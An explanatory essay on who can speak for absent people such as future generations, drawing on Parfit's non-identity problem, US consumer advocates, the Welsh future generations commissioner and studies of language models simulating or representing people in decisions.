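Even with no discounting, the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem raises a puzzle about whether a decision can harm people who aren't born yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes his best-known example, in which a community chooses to deplete its resources instead of conserving them. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and then life gets much worse.

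A community's choice to deplete or conserve its resources affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries entirely different people will exist depending on what it chose. If the community had conserved, the people who suffer from depletion would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, depletion hasn't made them worse off. On the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone, the community did nothing wrong, even though it seems obvious that it wronged these people.

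This applies to controllers too, even when their decisions are small. A traffic signal that delays someone's drive home by a minute could change which child they conceive. Any controller that runs long enough probably affects who is born.

However, the puzzle does not apply to people who already exist, who make up most of a controller's users for decades. Someone who will move to the valley in 2050 is probably alive now, living somewhere else. If the wells are dry when they arrive, they will be worse off, in the ordinary sense, than they would otherwise have been.

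Suppose everyone lives to 80 and the ages of a resource's users are spread evenly. Then the share of users t years from now who are already alive today is 1 − t/80.

| Years from now | Users who are alive today | What a loss counts for at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 69% | 48% |
| 50 | 38% | 23% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% |

For roughly the first 70 years, a planner who gave no weight to people born from now on would still give more weight to future users' losses than one who discounted those losses at 3% a year. For most roads, grids and aquifers, the discount rate is therefore a bigger threat to future users than the non-identity problem.

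Protecting future users who are already alive usually protects those not yet born too. Forty years from now, a controller can't keep the water table high for a 60-year-old without also doing so for the 20-year-old next door. The non-identity problem matters most when the harm begins after everyone alive today has died, as with waste that takes 150 years to leak into the groundwater.

For such cases, *Energy policy and the further future* (Parfit, 1983) proposed comparing different possible populations. A choice can then be bad because it leads to people with worse lives than others would have had in their place, even though it harms nobody in particular. On this view, the leak counts against the waste site just as it would if the same people would exist either way.

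The proposal fits most people's judgment about depletion, but it is hard to extend to choices that also change how many people will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theories of this kind lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A planner choosing where to bury waste doesn't have to solve that problem, since the number of people is likely to be similar wherever the waste goes. Someone still has to judge how those people would fare, whether a commissioner for future generations or a language model speaking as a future person.

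## Appointing people to speak for those who are absent

Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. Those generations can't choose the commissioner or dismiss one who serves them badly. The same is true of infants and whoever represents them, and of neighbours or pedestrians who never learn that they have a representative.

### Delegates, trustees and informal spokespeople

A delegate follows the expressed wishes of the people they represent, while a trustee does what they judge to be in those people's interests. Someone who speaks for a patient can act partly as a delegate if the patient left instructions. Infants and future users have left none, so only a trustee can represent them.

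The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in a 1967 book that representatives should use their own judgment about people's interests, but shouldn't keep going against their wishes without a good explanation. This is a useful check when people can object. For example, pedestrians can ask their representative why he or she supports longer waits at crossings. Because future users can't ask for an explanation, a careless trustee may be hard to tell from a good one.

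Many representatives hold no office. The philosopher Wendy Salkin's 2024 book is about informal political representatives, people who speak for a group without being selected by an election or other formal procedure. On her account, an audience gives them this role by treating them as speaking for the group. Suppose a council asks the one wheelchair user it knows what wheelchair users think of delivery robots, and takes the answer as the whole group's view. That person is now a representative, perhaps without wanting to be, and has some power over other wheelchair users and therefore some duties to them.

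Informal representatives can warn a council about blocked pavements years before anyone sets up a formal office to represent the people affected. But the council chooses whom to listen to, so it can avoid hearing about the pavements by choosing someone who is unlikely to complain.

### Whom would future people accept?

In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams start from the political theorist Michael Saward's view that to represent people is to make a claim, which those people can accept or reject. People who don't exist yet can do neither, so Byskov and Hyams propose asking whether we can reasonably expect that future people would approve of the representation if they could. Similarly, they say, a relative deciding for an unconscious patient should ask what the patient would have agreed to.

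A standard like this is easy to abuse, because any candidate can claim that future people would approve. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary 10-year-old living in 2050, who thanks today's adults: "Because you were bold, the air is clean." The device is harmless, but the office that represents future people also wrote their approval.

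Byskov and Hyams see this problem, and suggest two tests that are easier to check in climate policy:

- **Experience.** The representative should have lived with the harmful effects of climate change, or with hazards that it is likely to make worse.
- **Motivation.** The representative should want to represent future people fairly. Since candidates can fake this, Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological research suggesting that people who have been through something similar feel more empathy, and that empathy makes them more willing to help.

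They conclude that people already suffering from climate change are the best representatives.

Suppose a valley's water board wants someone to speak for the people who will live there in 2060. One candidate is a farmer whose well ran dry and who had to buy drinking water for two years. The other is a hydrologist who has studied the aquifer for decades but has never been short of water. Both tests favour the farmer. Byskov and Hyams point out that a representative can appoint scientific advisers, but can't easily acquire the experience of living through a shortage.

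Suppose the board proposes to pay for deeper wells where existing ones have run dry. The farmer would get water again, but the aquifer's water level would fall faster. Byskov and Hyams consider a similar objection, that people who are already suffering will favour short-term relief. They reply that what helps these people often helps later generations too, for example by reducing inequality, and that empathy would guide their choices.

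The first reply fails in this valley because water the farmer pumps today may not be there for later residents. The second works only if the farmer's empathy extends to people who don't exist yet and outweighs the farmer's own need for water, which is a lot to expect. On this decision, the people of 2060 would probably prefer the hydrologist, even though the farmer does better on both tests.

A farmer from another valley whose own wells have failed might be a better candidate than either, because they would know what a shortage is like and have nothing to gain from the vote. Byskov and Hyams would allow this, since they propose drawing representatives from anywhere in a country. But someone should also check what each candidate stands to gain from the decision.

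Byskov and Hyams argue that the institution should strike the balance between present and future people by deciding how much power each side's representatives have. Each representative is then free to argue for one side, much as a lawyer does.

### Advocates for electricity customers

The best measurements of what such a representative achieves come from American electricity regulation. Most states have a public office, the consumer advocate, that argues for customers when a utility wants to raise its prices. Unlike future people, these customers exist and can complain, but few households can afford a lawyer and an economist for a case that might change their bill by a few dollars.

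A state commission holds a hearing, called a rate review, to decide what a utility can charge. One of its decisions is the allowed return on equity, the profit shareholders may earn as a percentage of what they have invested. The advocate has no vote, but can see the utility's evidence, call expert witnesses and appeal to the courts. The commission can't simply ignore the advocate, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence.

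In 2006, for example, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. The state's advocate hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission settled on 10.045%.

In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) analysed all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. They compared outcomes with and without a consumer advocate, allowing for factors such as interest rates, fuel costs and state politics.

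| Outcome | Difference with an advocate |
|---|---|
| Chance that a utility has a rate review | 14 percentage points lower |
| Allowed return on equity | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Residential price divided by other customers' price | 0.12 lower, compared with an average of 1.38 |

The average utility had $1.75 billion of equity in 2007, so the lower return would cost it

0.45% × $1.75 billion = $7.9 million

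a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. An advocate's office typically cost $1 million to $2 million a year and covered every utility in its state.

### Did the advocates cause the difference?

States that create an advocate may be tougher on utilities even without one. Fremeth and colleagues therefore compared each state with itself over time, which removes the effect of any differences between states that don't change.

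The estimate therefore depends on states that gained an advocate during the study. Sixteen states created one between 1981 and 2007, but seven did so in 1981, so those seven have hardly any earlier data. The model also doesn't adjust for each year separately. If something besides interest rates and the other measured factors lowered returns across the country after the early 1980s, the estimated effect of the advocates would include some of that drop.

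Utilities also choose when to ask for more money. A utility that expects a hostile review can wait, so the reviews that take place may be the ones where the utility expects to do well. This would hide part of an advocate's effect. To correct for this, Fremeth and colleagues estimated how likely each utility was to have a review in a given year, then used the result to adjust their estimate for returns. This raised the estimated effect from 0.33 points to 0.45.

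Changes in a state's politics are harder to account for. If voters turn against utilities, the legislature may create an advocate and the commission may cut returns at the same time, without either causing the other. Fremeth and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that makes an advocate more likely but affects returns in no other way. They used whether a state has an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government but takes no part in rate reviews. With this method, the estimate rose to 0.83 points.

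They take the larger figure as a sign that 0.45 may be too low. But they chose ombudsmen partly because states that have one may favour consumers more, and that attitude could influence commissioners directly. The larger figure may therefore partly reflect the state's politics. The study makes it likely that advocates reduce returns, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

### Who paid for the households' savings

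A household would save $6.12 a year if every customer shared equally in the lower returns. The change in relative prices saves it another $42 a year. Only about an eighth of the total, which is about $48, comes from shareholders. The rest comes from shops, factories and other non-residential customers, who pay more.

This estimate is also the weaker of the two. Its data begin in 1990, so it depends on Tennessee, California and Wyoming, the only states that adopted an advocate after that. Fremeth and colleagues themselves advise caution about it.

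If this is right, the advocates mostly moved costs from one group of customers to another, as a demand-response programme can. Most advocates have a legal duty to represent all classes of customer, but Fremeth and colleagues had expected them to favour households, because elected politicians appoint them and householders vote. A corner shop may have nobody to speak for it, while a large factory can join an industrial users' group that hires its own experts.

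Future customers could lose too. If advocates discourage wasteful spending, everyone benefits, but if they also discourage useful maintenance, people will have more power cuts in 20 years. The study couldn't measure the advocates' effect on investment.

### Georgia without an advocate

Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn't Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years*, published in March 2026, reports that Georgia lawmakers cut off the advocate's funding in 2008, during the recession, and repealed the law behind the office two years later. Fremeth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no state that had dismantled its advocate, but their data end in 2007, so Georgia's case doesn't affect their estimates.

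Environmental groups still testify in Georgia, but they can't take part directly in settlement talks and often can't get the information that regulators and the utility, Georgia Power, have. Hearings that once took six months can now take a day, because the commission's staff and Georgia Power settle before anyone presents evidence. The commission took one day to approve passing $7.56 billion in nuclear reactor construction costs on to customers.

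Between 2010 and 2024, residential prices in Georgia rose by about 50% and industrial prices by 15%, so the ratio of residential to industrial prices rose by about 30% (1.50 / 1.15 = 1.30). Fremeth and colleagues estimate that losing an advocate would raise a similar ratio by roughly 9%. Even on the generous assumption that this estimate is right, the loss of the state's advocate would explain less than half of Georgia's increase. Comparing Georgia with similar states that kept their advocates would be a better test of the effect.

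Opponents of restoring the office say the commission already has staff who represent households and small businesses. Robert Baker, a former commissioner who has campaigned for the office since 2011, replies that these staff work for the commissioners and could lose their jobs for being uncooperative. His reply is strong because the commission has often overruled its staff in Georgia Power's favour, and an outside advocate could at least appeal to a court.

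The opponents also question the office's projected cost of about $1 million a year. But if an advocate had persuaded the commission to reject 0.1% of the $7.56 billion, the saving would have paid for the office for more than seven years.

The latest attempt to restore it was the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 94*. A Senate committee approved an amended version on 18 February 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) lists no later action and marks the bill as dead. According to Inside Climate News, Matt Brass, the chair of the Senate Rules Committee, didn't bring it to a vote. He had received campaign donations from Georgia Power, though that doesn't show why he held the bill back. Bills that fail in 2026 don't carry over to 2027, according to a Georgia Public Service Commission newsletter, so supporters will need to introduce a new one.

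Supporters of reviving the office may now face less resistance from the commission, which testified against the bill in 2025, when all five commissioners were Republicans. The two Democrats who have since joined support reviving the office, and 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) reports that Democrats won a 3–2 majority on the commission in November 2026. But only the legislature can recreate the office by law.

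### The Welsh commissioner and the M4

An office for future generations has a harder job, because the people it represents cannot vote for politicians who support it. Byskov and Hyams mention such offices in Hungary, New Zealand and Wales, and a former one in Israel, and describe their powers as significantly limited.

In Wales, ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. Under a 2015 law, the commissioner can review how well a public body considers the long-term effects of its decisions and make recommendations, but can't veto anything. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal. The office uses this power on energy as well as roads, judging by the title of Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026), which concerns "Project Ynni" ("ynni" is Welsh for energy).

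The best-known test of the commissioner's influence is a proposed relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it. But *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026) reports that he did so because of cost as well as the environment. The government might have cancelled the road because of cost alone, so it's hard to say how much difference the commissioner made.

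The issue returned on 6 October 2026. That morning, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reported that the current commissioner, Derek Walker, had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". A few hours later, ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). The study could include a new motorway, but the government has ruled out the route that Drakeford rejected. According to Mansfield's *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road* (2026), the Labour party, which Drakeford led in Wales, now supports a relief road again.

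The warning didn't stop the study, but the commissioner may still influence what comes out of it, including whether a road is built. The choice of options may be a bigger limitation. Ames (2026), in *In search of the least best solution*, points out that an earlier government review left out tolls and other road charges because the government wasn't pursuing them. If ministers decide which options to study, a representative who can only comment on those options may never get to argue for the one that future people would want.

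The commissioner's annual report has a section called "Impact at a Glance", but the office has an interest in making its own work look good. An outsider can't copy the method of Fremeth and colleagues, because there is one commissioner instead of 33 advocates and no set of 1,349 similar decisions. A simpler method would be for public bodies to publish their draft plans before the commissioner comments, so that outsiders could compare them with the final plans. This would miss improvements that bodies make to their drafts because they expect criticism, just as counting rate reviews misses the increases that utilities never ask for.

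### Designing the office

These cases suggest five things to settle when setting up such an office, and a warning sign for each.

| Choice | A safer arrangement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Name the groups it covers, and make it report who would pay for its proposals | Its gains come from people nobody represents |
| Funding | Several years at a time, from a budget that the operator and regulator don't control | Its budget shrinks after it wins a case |
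| Access to data | The regulator's files and the right to question the operator | It relies on the operator's own summaries |
| Power to delay | Enough time to respond before a decision or settlement | Others reach a deal before it has presented evidence |
| Term | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons | It never opposes the person who appointed it |

SB 94 would have given the advocate strong powers to get data but less independence. The advocate would have had the same access to the commission's files as the commissioners and could have demanded evidence from utilities. The commission couldn't have heard a case without giving the advocate ten days' written notice. But the governor could have dismissed the director without giving a reason, and the office's money would have come from funds that the legislature gives the commission. The 2008 office lost its funding before it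 lost its legal basis, so supporters should probably worry more about the budget than about the wording of the mandate.

The bill's mandate covered households and businesses with up to ten employees and $100,000 of yearly profit. The advocate would speak for the corner shop, but a business with 11 employees would still have no representative. Covering small businesses would also make the advocate's job harder, since moving costs from households to businesses would hurt some of the advocate's clients.

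A veto is more powerful than a delay, but usually a worse idea. Someone with a veto has to weigh everybody's interests, which conflicts with the job of arguing for one group. If the representative can only delay a decision, and the decision-maker must answer in writing, the representative can remain an advocate. Requiring a written answer is important. Fremeth and colleagues warn that British regulators have weaker duties to give reasons and can more easily disregard an advocate. A veto makes more sense for permanent harm, such as emptying an aquifer, but the legislature should still be able to override it.

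An office is captured when it starts to serve the people it's supposed to challenge. Capture is hard to see from outside, because an advocate who rarely objects may be captured or may think the proposals are fair. To tell which, an independent reviewer could check a random sample of the cases the advocate didn't contest for mistakes worth contesting.

The same sample could reveal neglected groups. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that advocates reduce returns by 0.59 points for a utility that serves a whole state, compared with 0.45 for an average one. An advocate with a fixed budget has good reason to concentrate on the largest utilities, but doing so leaves customers of small ones with less protection.

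### Questioning an automated controller

Suppose a city uses a learned controller to run its traffic signals and creates an advocate for pedestrians. Giving the advocate a right to see documents, like the one in SB 94, would be a good start, because the advocate could read the controller's objective and discover, for instance, that it counts only vehicles.

But documents can't show how the controller would behave if it counted pedestrians. To find out, the advocate has to retrain the controller with a different weight and run it, which requires the training program and simulation as well as the finished controller. Without them, the advocate can't check a claim by the city that shorter waits for pedestrians would cause terrible queues.

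The advocate also needs measurements from outside the system, because button records miss so many pedestrians. Its budget should include money for people to count pedestrians at junctions.

Ten days' notice is practical for a rate review, but not for each decision of a traffic signal that makes one every few seconds. The advocate should instead get notice of changes to the objective, the weights, the constraints or the sensors, and of any retraining that noticeably changes how long people wait. If the advocate can pause a change, the city should keep the previous version running during the pause, because switching to an old fixed timing plan could leave pedestrians worse off than the change would.

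In a power shortage, even a short pause could be dangerous, so an advocate for households would have to examine the plan for power cuts beforehand and get a record of each cut afterwards. Texas didn't require utilities to publish such records. In either case, the law should name a person who has to answer the advocate's questions. A city shouldn't be able to answer only that its controller set the waiting time, just as a utility can't justify a price to a commission by saying that a spreadsheet calculated it.

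This work takes people who understand both the software and how the streets work. Advocates' offices in the American study typically had 10 to 15 staff, too few to test every junction in a large city. A team that size could test the busiest junctions and a few others picked at random, so that people at quiet junctions aren't left out.

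## Using language models to speak for those who are absent

The foreword to the Welsh commissioner's annual report is written in the voice of "Ameerah", an imaginary 10-year-old. People could use a language model to play Ameerah at every meeting, where, unlike the foreword, it could answer questions and raise objections, for example to a plan that would empty the aquifer under her town.

In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) propose using AI to speak for future people, nature and others who can't speak for themselves in a decision. They call the output of such a system "AI Voice". One of their examples is a London exhibition in which the conservation charity WWF used AI to narrate possible futures for the British environment. They suggest going further and letting AI speak in discussions.

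Using a language model to speak for absent people is most attractive when nobody else would. Suppose a valley's water board meets every month and no member has any reason to mention the people who will live there in 2060. A human trustee might do better than a model, but an office with 15 staff can't send someone to every board in the country. A model costs very little, has learned a lot about aquifers from its training data, and has no personal interest in the water. A pointless question from it would take up a minute of the board's time, but a good one might help the board spot a problem before the water runs out. The board can benefit from such questions without believing that the model knows what people will think in 2060.

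That defence covers a model that asks questions, but a model could have more power. Scheuermann and Aristidou distinguish the right to speak from the right to decide. In their scheme, a "consultant" can only speak, while a "collaborator" can also vote. Predicting opinions falls between the two, because a board may treat a predicted majority almost like a vote.

| Role | Example | What has to be true for it to help |
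|---|---|---|
| Raising points | Asks who will pay to deepen the wells in 2060 | The point is worth discussing, whoever thought of it |
| Predicting opinions | Estimates that 70% of future residents would want rationing now | The estimate is accurate |
| Casting votes | Votes against deeper wells | The judgment is sound, and somebody had the authority to give the model a vote |

Most proposals for having language models vote on people's behalf involve people who could agree to it. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) concerns votes at company meetings, where a shareholder who dislikes how a model voted can withdraw its authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* speculates that citizens could authorise a model to vote for them. Scheuermann and Aristidou want affected people and experts to decide which rights a model gets, but the people of 2060 can't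 take part, so the experts would have to decide without them.

### Nineteen students and an empty chair

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a model in the least powerful role, which is to raise points, at a three-day assembly where 19 undergraduates discussed how their university should reach its climate targets. The students were volunteers who already cared about sustainability, and the assembly included no staff.

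The test took an hour, with the students in four groups. For the first half hour, they drafted questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed the conversation. The groups then used the tool.

1. The language model GPT-4o read the transcript and invented three people whose views were missing. Each had a life story, an income and a political leaning, and at least one had to care little about sustainability.
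2. The students read the three biographies and picked a person.
3. The model wrote what that person agreed with, disagreed with and found missing in the conversation.
4. The facilitator could ask for a question from that person, and the students decided whether to put it to the panel.

The invented people were often local shopkeepers or staff who look after the university's buildings. Fulay and Roy report five average ratings of the activity. The highest was 6.16, for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, and the lowest was 5.42, for the generated questions.

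Some of those questions influenced the students. After an invented business owner asked how the university's plans could avoid straining small firms' budgets, one group decided to ask the panel how the university's environmental policies might affect small businesses nearby. But the students dropped most of the generated questions, often because they were too general or repeated what the group already had. This may be partly because Fulay and Roy had told the model to keep its questions "relatively general".

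The study had no control group. Every group used the tool after half an hour of its own discussion. Another half-hour with a facilitator asking "who isn't here?" might also have produced questions about small businesses. The students' empathy for people with different views on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11, but they had also spent the day in other discussions. Fulay and Roy acknowledge this and suggest a randomised experiment. They got the idea for the tool after watching students at an earlier assembly struggle to play assigned characters, so role-play would be a natural comparison.

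No one asked real shopkeepers or maintenance staff whether the model had represented them well, although the organisers could have invited some. One student warned that the tool might become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

The model also decided who was missing, which is arguably a bigger job than writing what they would say. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that when language models invent populations, the people are mostly young, educated and Western. Fulay and Roy reduced this risk by requiring the model to choose people who weren't undergraduates. A safer approach is to start from a list of affected groups that people have compiled and checked, and use the model only to suggest additions.

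### Predicting votes and judging interests

A model that votes for someone could act as a delegate or as a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using four models and 100 fictional American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o wrote.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the person in the short term and the long term. In one version, the score for each option was

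α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit,

and the model voted for the option with the higher score. Suppose it judges that deeper wells would be worth 80 to a resident soon and 20 later, while leaving the wells alone would be worth 40 soon and 70 later. With α at 0.8, deeper wells win by 68 to 46. With α at 0.2, they lose by 64 to 32. The person who sets α can therefore decide the vote, much as a planner can by choosing a discount rate, and the benefits themselves are only the model's estimates.

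The researchers also asked each model how it would vote without any voter in mind, which they call its default. On contested issues such as immigration and healthcare, the models agreed with their own defaults at these rates:

| Fictional voters | Model as delegate | Model as trustee, long-term weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
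| Income below $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income above $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

A trustee is supposed to depart from people's wishes sometimes, so these shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. Someone on a low income might be better off with a policy they would vote against. But the shifts were largest for the people whose predicted wishes differed most from the model's default, which would also happen if the model were just replacing their wishes with its default.

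The trustee looked better on five topics where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model's default matched the experts on all five topics, so the experiment can't distinguish a trustee that weighs evidence well from one that votes for the model's default. The models didn't always move towards their defaults, though. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini agreed with its own default on tariffs in only 3% of votes, down from 64%. A better test would use questions on which the model's default is known to be wrong.

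The study also has no real voters to compare its results with. The 19% for Republicans is a model's prediction about people generated by the same model or another one.

Future people have expressed no wishes, so a model can represent them only as a trustee, and its defaults seem to have the most influence in that role. If hundreds of water boards used the same model, they might all get the same opinions from "the people of 2060" and mistake this for independent agreement. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustee-like systems could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models.

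### Models deliberating with other models

A board might try to avoid relying on a single model's opinion by simulating an assembly of future residents. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, examined how well groups of models deliberate. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents twice answered a survey about a topic that a real citizens' assembly had discussed. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents held a discussion between the two surveys, and the rest served as a control.

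The survey asks people to rate considerations, such as "healthcare costs too much", and to rank policies. The score for a group is

1 − 2 × average gap between agreement on considerations and agreement on policies,

where the average covers every pair of members and agreement is a correlation. If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. People can score well while disagreeing about everything, as long as their disagreement about policy reflects a similar disagreement about the considerations.

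| Measure | People | Groups of models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Improvement in consistency score | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Spread of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Spread of views after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The models' contributions were about as respectful and well reasoned as those of people in a separate European deliberation, but their initial positions had only a third of the spread found in the real assemblies. The narrow spread is unsurprising because all five agents had the same instructions, most groups consisted of five copies of one model, and Flechtner had turned off the randomness in their answers. Groups that mixed different companies' models reached a spread of about 9.5, half the human figure.

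Flechtner therefore ran a smaller trial of 60 discussions in which each agent received a different viewpoint, based on real people's survey answers. The spread rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the consistency score didn't improve. In human assemblies, people's policy rankings converged more than their views on the considerations did. The agents instead came to agree more about the considerations, while their policy rankings didn't change. Flechtner takes this as a sign that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions.

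The way Flechtner built the viewpoints may explain part of this result. The instructions described a group as rating a consideration "very high" even when its real members were only 0.64 standard deviations above average. Five agents with exaggerated views may behave differently from five ordinary citizens, whichever model is used. Each viewpoint also got one agent regardless of how many people held it, so on Swiss healthcare one agent represented 21 people and another represented one person.

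These results count against simulated assemblies more than against the empty chair, where the students did the deliberating and the model only gave them something to discuss. Flechtner accepts that use, listing prompts that raise overlooked considerations among the legitimate uses. The objection is to treating a model's contribution as the considered view of the group it simulates.

### Agents that interview people first

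Representation works better when the represented person can take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

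Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a longer satisfaction questionnaire. On the 1-to-10 scale, the agents closed a little over half of the gap.

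Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". They changed their own views slightly more when they took part directly, by 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9. The "direct" discussion included no other people, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with an ordinary meeting. When asked, participants split evenly between having an agent and talking to other humans.

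In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its simulated client wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their client's preferences as numbers. Speaking later also helped. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

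This gives whoever sets up the discussion a lot of power. A water company could have the agent for future residents speak first, in short, polite messages, and have its own agent speak last, in long, stubborn messages full of exact figures. That could tilt the outcome toward the company, even though the minutes would show that future residents had a representative.

A living client can correct an agent that misrepresents them. *Habermolt* (2026), for example, describes a platform where an agent speaks for its user while the user is away, and the user can inspect and correct the result at any time. For people who can't do this, somebody else should check the agent's instructions. A board could publish the instructions, give every agent the same speaking limits, and rerun the discussion with the instructions worded differently to see whether the outcome changes.

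### Caricatures and averages

Accuracy matters more once a model predicts opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares four models' simulated answers with people's answers in two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. The models predicted each person's answers from their age, sex, education and similar details.

The language models exaggerated how much personal details such as political views matter. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the simulated answers they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to about 67%. So a simulated conservative's answers are much more predictable than a real one's. If asked which group held a view most strongly, the models would have picked the wrong group in at least half of cases.

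The models also failed to beat a simple table that predicts the most common answer among people with similar details. On American attitudes, the best model only matched the table's 59% accuracy, and on the international survey every model did worse by 11 to 22 percentage points. The larger of two Llama models was more accurate than the smaller one on both surveys.

Models did much better at reproducing a whole population's answers, at least when Chen and colleagues asked them for percentages instead of one answer per person. A model can therefore look impressive in a demonstration that covers only national averages, even if it would misrepresent every minority in the country.

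Other studies found the opposite error. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), models often simulate very similar answers for groups that differ a lot. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and that racial identity was the least reliable attribute. The two errors may come from different models, questions or ways of prompting. They are hard to correct because a user would need to know whether a model is exaggerating or ignoring a particular group's views.

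Both errors could affect people in places that produce little training data. On one task in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), people were correct about 87% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the best of seven models.

The best reply is that most of these tests used ordinary models given a short description of a person. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models on a large collection of survey results and greatly improved their predictions, including for groups that weren't in the training data. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to models without such training. A town that wants to predict what its wheelchair users think might therefore get a decent estimate from a specially trained model. But the method still depends on surveying some group of people, and a town that can pay for a survey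 could ask its wheelchair users directly.

### False assurance

A poor prediction does more damage if nobody notices it's wrong. Mills and Sætra point out that someone who needs a model to learn about a group usually knows too little about it to spot the model's mistakes. The board may then feel that it has dealt with the problem and stop looking for real people to consult.

*AI Agents in Global Governance* (Albrecht, 2025) defends simulated representatives for cases where consultation is slow or dangerous. A United Nations University project called "Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla" is testing avatars that speak as a refugee and a combatant from the border between Sudan and Chad. The avatars combine a language model with a store of information about people there. Aid workers might use something similar for a quick assessment in an area they can't safely visit.

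Albrecht wants such avatars to supplement real participation, and wants the people they portray to be informed and able to opt out. This is partly because taking part in decisions is a right as well as a source of information, so even a perfectly accurate Amina couldn't take a refugee's place. Being able to opt out is a good safeguard for people who know the avatar exists, but a refugee without internet access may not know, and people who haven't been born yet can't opt out.

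Mills and Sætra's warning about groups that decision-makers oppose, rather than merely overlook, applies here too. If the delivery company had a model speak for the couriers its robots will replace, it could claim to have listened to them while changing the model's instructions whenever the simulated courier said something inconvenient. Mills and Sætra cite a study in which police officers tended to follow an AI's recommendations only when these matched what they already wanted to do.

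A model can still help such a group if the group controls it. Mills and Sætra suggest that people who can't afford experts could use one to understand technical documents and prepare evidence. The couriers could have a model check the company's impact assessment for weak assumptions. This makes the couriers harder to ignore in court or in the press, though it doesn't force the company to change anything.

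Future people can't control a model, but an independent commissioner could control one for them. The board should also have to answer the model's points in writing, as it would a human advocate's. If the wells run dry, there will be a record that the board was warned and dismissed the warning.

### A test on people who can answer

Before a town uses a model to speak for people it can't consult, it should test the model on people it can consult. For example, the town might ask wheelchair users what they think about delivery robots.

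1. **Collect the real answers first.** Ask 200 randomly chosen wheelchair users from the region what worries them, and whether they would prefer slower robots or wider pavements. Keep the answers private, so that they can't end up in the model's training data.
2. **Fix the instructions.** Someone with no stake in the result writes ten versions before seeing any answers.
3. **Include cheap alternatives.** A council officer with a checklist could also list likely worries, and the preferences of the whole town could serve as a simple prediction.
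4. **Score each role separately.** A model may be good at raising points and bad at predicting opinions.
5. **Ask the group.** Show wheelchair users the model's speech next to one by a real wheelchair user, without labels, and ask which they would accept on their behalf.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Wheelchair users | Model | Cheap alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worries raised, out of the 12 that users named | 12 | 9 | 7 |
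| Worries raised that no user shared | None | 4 | 1 |
| Share who prefer slower robots | 55% | 80% | 60% |

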